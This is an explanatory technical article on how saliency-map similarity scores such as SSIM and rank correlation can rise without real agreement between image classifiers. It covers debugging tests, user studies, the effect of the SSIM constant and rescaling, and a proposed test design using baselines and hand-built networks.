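The 2020 debugging tests include a comparison between networks with very little in common. The team computed maps of Fashion MNIST pictures for a network trained on that collection, then compared them with maps of the same pictures from three other networks, trained to classify handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average SSIM over 190 pictures, followed by the rank correlation.

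| Second network's training images | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.70 / 0.001 | 0.54 / 0.001 | 0.81 / 0.51 |
| Birds and dogs | 0.70 / 0.001 | 0.50 / 0.008 | 0.82 / 0.08 |
| ImageNet | 0.57 / −0.002 | 0.46 / −0.010 | 0.80 / 0.25 |

The raw gradient maps of a clothing classifier and a bird-and-dog classifier look moderately similar by SSIM but unrelated by rank correlation. SmoothGrad lowered the SSIM in all three comparisons and left the rank correlation near zero, so it did not create apparent agreement here. Guided Backpropagation raised both scores in all three. Its rank correlation reached 0.51 in the comparison with the digit network, even though that network was never trained on clothing.

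Another test compared two networks that differed in whether a particular training image was correctly labelled. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels in the bird-and-dog collection and found that the maps for an affected image had an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99 with those from a network trained with the correct label. This held for every method, so using raw gradients did not avoid the similarity. But the similarity may be partly justified. The network trained on the flipped labels had a training accuracy of 93.2 per cent, so it may have learned as few as a third of the wrong labels. For images whose wrong labels it had not learned, both networks would give the same answer, and there would be no reason for their maps to differ.

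### How people judge the maps

In the user study that accompanied the debugging tests, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend each classifier. One classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds, because every breed had its own background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas.

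| Classifier | Mean rating with raw gradient maps | Mean rating with SmoothGrad maps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.88 | 3.77 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 |

The differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, so there is no sign that smoothing made people trust the faulty classifier more. The testers were less sure about this classifier than about classifiers with other faults, which they rejected mainly because the predictions were wrong. The study left out Guided Backpropagation because the team chose from methods that had done better in tests with random weights.

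The 2022 study recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants used the same scale, and only one group was warned that the classifiers might rely on shortcuts. Among people without the warning, the median rating of a shortcut classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with predictions alone. The drop was statistically significant, but a rating of 3 is not a clear rejection. The warning did not help SmoothGrad users, whose median stayed at 3. The median was 2 only among people who received both the warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

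This study had no raw gradient group, so it cannot separate the effect of smoothing from the effect of showing any map at all. Participants in both studies rated classifiers but did not judge whether two classifiers' maps showed the same evidence. How often people wrongly conclude that they do, and whether de-noising makes this mistake more common, remains untested.

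## How similarity scores can rise without agreement

SSIM can rise because two maps have become flatter, even if the pixels they mark as important overlap no more than before. Researchers still use it to compare models. For example, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) applies it to heatmaps from full-precision networks and from quantized versions, which store their numbers less precisely.

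### The constant in the SSIM formula

Take two patches with a mean of zero, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$. For these the SSIM formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = w + (1-w)\rho, \qquad w = \frac{C_2}{2s^2 + C_2}$$

The score is a weighted average of 1 and the correlation, and the 1 gets more weight in flatter patches. The table uses $C_2 = 0.0036$, the usual value for maps with values from −1 to 1.

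| Standard deviation in each patch | Unrelated patches ($\rho = 0$) | Half-correlated ($\rho = 0.5$) | Exactly opposite ($\rho = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.58 | −0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

When patches have a standard deviation of 0.03, unrelated ones score 0.67. Even exactly opposite patches score 0.33, which is higher than the average of 0.239 that Bansal and colleagues found between the raw maps of their ordinary and robust ResNet-50s.

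Patches rarely have a mean of exactly zero, and the brightness part of the formula lowers the score when the means differ. Flatter patches still score much higher. For independent Gaussian pixels in windows 5 pixels wide, the expected score is about 0.01 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.58 at 0.03.

Binder and colleagues derived a more general form of $w$, with a separate variance for each patch, to show that noisy maps can score too low. It also shows that flat maps can score too high.

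According to *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on comparing scientific data, the inventors of SSIM called their constants "somewhat arbitrary" but thought the index was "fairly insensitive" to them. Their view is reasonable for photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 255, $C_2$ is 58.5, which raises the score of unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 50 by only about 0.01. *DSSIM* adds that the constants deserve particular attention when the data are floating-point numbers, as they are in saliency maps.

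### Dividing by the largest value

Bansal and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, so a single extreme pixel can determine the contrast of all the others. Suppose two unrelated maps, each 224 pixels wide, have values with a standard deviation of 0.2. If one pixel in each map, in a different place, becomes 6.7 times as strong as the old maximum, rescaling shrinks the standard deviation of the other pixels to 0.03. With windows 11 pixels wide, each extreme pixel affects only 121 of about 46,000 windows. Based on the figures in the table, the average SSIM rises from 0.04 to about 0.66. The rank correlation stays near zero because rescaling does not change the order of the pixels.

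De-noising could raise similarity scores without agreement between the maps if it removed faint static and left a few strong pixels. It could also lower the scores if averaging reduced the peaks more than the other values, because dividing by the smaller maximum would then stretch those values and raise the contrast.

Something like this may have happened in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. SmoothGrad lowered the SSIM between a clothing classifier's maps and a bird-and-dog classifier's maps from 0.70 to 0.50, while their rank correlation stayed near zero. With the usual scaling, the SSIM between unrelated patches would also fall from 0.70 to 0.50 if their standard deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042.

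A loss of contrast could also produce the whole rise from 0.239 to 0.377 that Bansal and colleagues found with Guided Backpropagation. Suppose ResNet-R's map has a standard deviation of 0.05 in a typical patch, and de-noising lowers that of the ordinary network's map from 0.095 to 0.059. The SSIM would then rise from 0.24 to 0.38 even if the maps were uncorrelated throughout. These standard deviations are hypothetical, but anyone with the maps could check them by computing the actual values in each patch. But lower contrast cannot explain the entire SmoothGrad result, because the rank correlation also rose.

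In the supplement's Gradient times Input example, the SSIM was 0.79 before any de-noising. Unrelated patches with a standard deviation of 0.022 would score as high, but another likely cause is that both maps contain the photograph. The ordinary network's Guided Backpropagation map scored 0.88 against the same robust map. When scores start this high, a further rise is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated maps would score.

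There are several partial remedies:

- Binder and colleagues normalised each map by its second moment, the average of its squared values. In the example with the two bright pixels, a scale based on this average would change by only about 1 per cent. A map with a few strong regions would still have nearly blank patches elsewhere.
- *Noise-Robust One-Bit Diffraction Tomography and Optimal Dose Fractionation* (2023) drops the brightness part of SSIM and sets $C_2$ to zero, so that unrelated patches score zero on average. The formula is then undefined for two blank patches, and the faintest static counts as much as a strong signal.
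- *Advancing Digital Twin Generation Through a Novel Simulation Framework and Quantitative Benchmarking* (2026) compares pictures of reconstructed objects on a plain background, which pushed SSIM up even for poor reconstructions. The remedy there was to ignore pixels that are background in both pictures. Saliency maps have no agreed background value, so a user would have to choose a threshold.

A large uniform area can also hide differences. *CSIM* (2024) lists this among the known limits of SSIM, along with a tendency to give higher scores to blurrier images. Both limits matter for de-noised maps, which are often smoother than raw ones and may differ only in a small region.

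### Chance levels for smooth and sparse maps

Adebayo and colleagues checked their similarity scores against random maps and found that SSIM does not rate every pair of maps as similar. Besides raw gradients, they compared Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input maps with Gaussian noise, and the average SSIM scores were 0.00018 and 0.00023, respectively. Two maps of uniform noise scored 0.00076.

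But this does not establish the chance level for two sparse maps, because noise has high contrast. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58, which makes the denominator of the formula large whatever the other map contains. A blank map would score at most about 0.01 against such noise, while two blank maps would score 1.

The values in a smooth map change little within a small window, so the SSIM between two smooth maps depends mostly on whether their patches have similar means. Maps of natural photographs may well have similar means in the same places, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

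Comparing maps of different images gives a more realistic chance level, because it preserves the smoothness, sparsity and scaling the method produces. In the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, SmoothGrad raised this chance level by factors of about 1.3 and 1.6 on the two tasks. The increase Bansal and colleagues found with SmoothGrad, up to 1.4 times, is similar. The X-ray figures may not apply to ImageNet, because chest X-rays resemble each other more than ordinary photographs do, and Arun and colleagues also blurred their SmoothGrad maps.

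Researchers who compare attention maps with human gaze have focused more on baselines. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes simple maps computed from image statistics and reports each at the amount of blur that suits it best, so that no baseline loses merely because it is too sharp. Some of its scores also have a fixed chance level. One is the probability that a map ranks a pixel people looked at above another pixel in the same image, which is 0.5 by chance.

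Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* gives every image a randomly generated "nonsensical" explanation as a baseline. This is better than no baseline, but random values may not match the smoothness or sparsity of a real map.

### Signs and shared edges

Removing the signs from two maps can turn strong disagreement into apparent agreement. Suppose one patch has a mean of 0.1 and the other a mean of −0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 and no correlation between them. Their SSIM is −0.64. Taking absolute values changes the means to 0.1 and 0.2 and raises the score to 0.66, if the constants in the SSIM formula stay the same.

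Taking absolute values also makes the score depend more on the photograph the maps share. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, as a stand-in for Gradient times Input maps with meaningless gradients, and found that the structure of the image dominated the products. For example, if a white object fills a fifth of a black image and we multiply the image by two independent sets of random numbers between −1 and 1, the signed products have a linear correlation of zero on average. Their absolute values have a correlation of 0.71, because both are zero wherever the image is black.

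HOG correlation ignores overall brightness but responds strongly to shared outlines. LIME divides an image into small regions and scores each one. Bansal and colleagues ran it several times on the same network with different random seeds, and the HOG correlations between the maps were high even when other scores showed that the maps had changed considerably. The researchers suggest that the region boundaries, which come from the image, imposed the same outlines every time. Maps from two different classifiers could get a high HOG correlation for the same reason.

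Other similarity measures can have the same problem as SSIM. When *Playing the Network Backward* compared maps of a trained and a fully randomised vision transformer, one method's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG correlation of 0.469.

SSIM can also understate how similar two images look. *Understanding SSIM* (Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, 2020) shows finely patterned images that score close to zero even though viewers can hardly tell them apart on a high-resolution screen. Two saliency maps with a low SSIM may therefore still look alike to a reader.

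### A proposed test

To find out whether de-noising creates apparent agreement, researchers would need to measure how much of each similarity score remains when the classifiers share no evidence. No published study appears to have carried out the full design proposed below. Arun and colleagues came closest, using mismatched images, random weights and retrained copies, but they did not compare ordinary with adversarially trained networks or test whether a map can be traced to the network that produced it.

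The test would use at least two ordinary and two adversarially trained networks of the same design, each trained from a different seed, and several copies with random weights. It would compute raw, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation maps for every network and make four comparisons with each method:

| Comparison | What could make the maps similar | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and robust network, same image | Any of the causes below, plus evidence that both networks use | The result to explain |
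| Ordinary and robust network, different images | The method, the scaling and the usual layout of photographs | Chance level |
| Random and robust network, same image | The method, the scaling, the picture and the network design | Chance level |
| Two ordinary networks, same image | The same causes, plus identical data and training method | Practical ceiling |

Let $s_{\text{models}}$ be the score in the first row, $s_{\text{chance}}$ the higher of the two chance levels and $s_{\text{copies}}$ the score in the last row. The adjusted score is

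$$q = \frac{s_{\text{models}} - s_{\text{chance}}}{s_{\text{copies}} - s_{\text{chance}}}$$

$q$ is 0 if the two models match no better than chance and 1 if they match as well as two copies of one model. Suppose the raw maps score 0.24, with a chance level of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.30, so $q$ is 0.70. If the de-noised maps score 0.38, with a chance level of 0.35 and a ceiling of 0.45, $q$ is 0.30. De-noising would have raised the similarity score but lowered the agreement relative to these limits. When the ceiling is close to the chance level, $q$ becomes unstable, so the four original scores should appear alongside it.

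The main comparison should apply the same method to both networks. A second comparison could leave the robust network's map raw, as Bansal and colleagues did, to test whether de-noising can make an ordinary network's map look like a robust network's. The scores should include signed and unsigned rank correlation. Any SSIM values should come with the constants, the window size and the typical contrast within a patch.

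SmoothGrad also needs to be tested at several noise levels, because a result at one level may not hold at another. Bansal and colleagues changed the level from 20 per cent to 10 and 30 per cent, and for one image the ordinary ResNet-50's maps had an SSIM of only 0.23 with its map at 20 per cent. ResNet-R's maps of the same image scored 0.85. They chose this image because the difference between the two networks was largest there.

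Another check is whether the kind of network can still be identified from its map. For each image, one can test whether an ordinary network's map is closer to a second ordinary network's map or to a robust network's. If the kind of training has no detectable effect on the score, the second ordinary network's map will be closer about half the time. With the 1,735 images that Bansal and colleagues used, the standard error of that share would be about 1.2 percentage points. This error accounts only for the choice of images, so the comparison would need to be repeated with more pairs of networks.

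If de-noising raised the chance levels as much as the similarity between models, and the maps could no longer be used to identify the kind of network that produced them, the method would be creating only the appearance of agreement. If the chance levels stayed low and the maps remained identifiable, the increase in similarity would more likely reflect something both networks had learned. The result could also be mixed, because a method could remove some differences and reveal others.

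### Networks with known evidence

Even this test could not show that two trained networks use the same pixels. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by building networks with hand-set weights, so they knew which pixels affected the output.

Designing only the images does not ensure that a network uses the intended objects. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. When they showed it the objects separately, it classified the edge objects correctly every time but the central ones only half the time. A saliency map that ignored the centre would have been correct, although the researchers had intended both objects to matter.

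The main hand-built network takes an image of four coloured patches on a dark background and outputs the colour with the most pixels. One part detects exact colours and another counts the pixels of each. Every pixel of the winning colour is evidence for the answer, every pixel of the other three colours is evidence against it, and the background has no effect. About half the pixels inside each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour. A saliency method that highlights a whole patch therefore marks many pixels that the network does not use.

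Guided Backpropagation made this kind of mistake in a related network that counts white pixels. It found most of the relevant pixels but also marked black ones inside the patches. Two networks that relied on different pixels within the same patch could then have similar maps. In the colour task, DeepSHAP, an approximate version of SHAP, usually found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed the test when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs and failed when they scored positive and negative evidence separately.

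These experiments compared each map with the known evidence, not with another network's map, and did not include SmoothGrad. But the same approach could supply pairs of networks for the proposed test. Zhang and colleagues describe how to choose some of the counting weights at random and calculate the others so that the count stays correct. Two networks built this way would have different weights but use exactly the same pixels. Another pair could detect different colours in the same image and share no evidence. A useful saliency method should give similar maps for the first pair and different maps for the second.

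SmoothGrad would need a modified network, such as one whose colour detectors have a wider tolerance. The current detectors respond only if each colour value is within one level of its target, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the noise had a standard deviation of 15 per cent of that range, or about 38 levels, fewer than one coloured pixel in 100,000 would still register. SmoothGrad would then be explaining how the network handles colours it was not built to recognise.

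Unfamiliar colours also distort a common test of saliency maps, which inserts pixels in order of their scores and measures the network's output. When Zhang and colleagues made their network respond unpredictably to such colours, the test's ranking of methods correlated at 0.02 with the ranking based on the known evidence, compared with 0.42 without the unpredictable responses.

Hand-built networks do not fully resemble trained ones, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a method that correctly tells two hand-built networks apart might still fail on a ResNet-50. A failure on hand-built networks would be more informative, because if a method gives matching maps to two networks known to use different pixels, a match between two trained networks is weak evidence that they use the same pixels.
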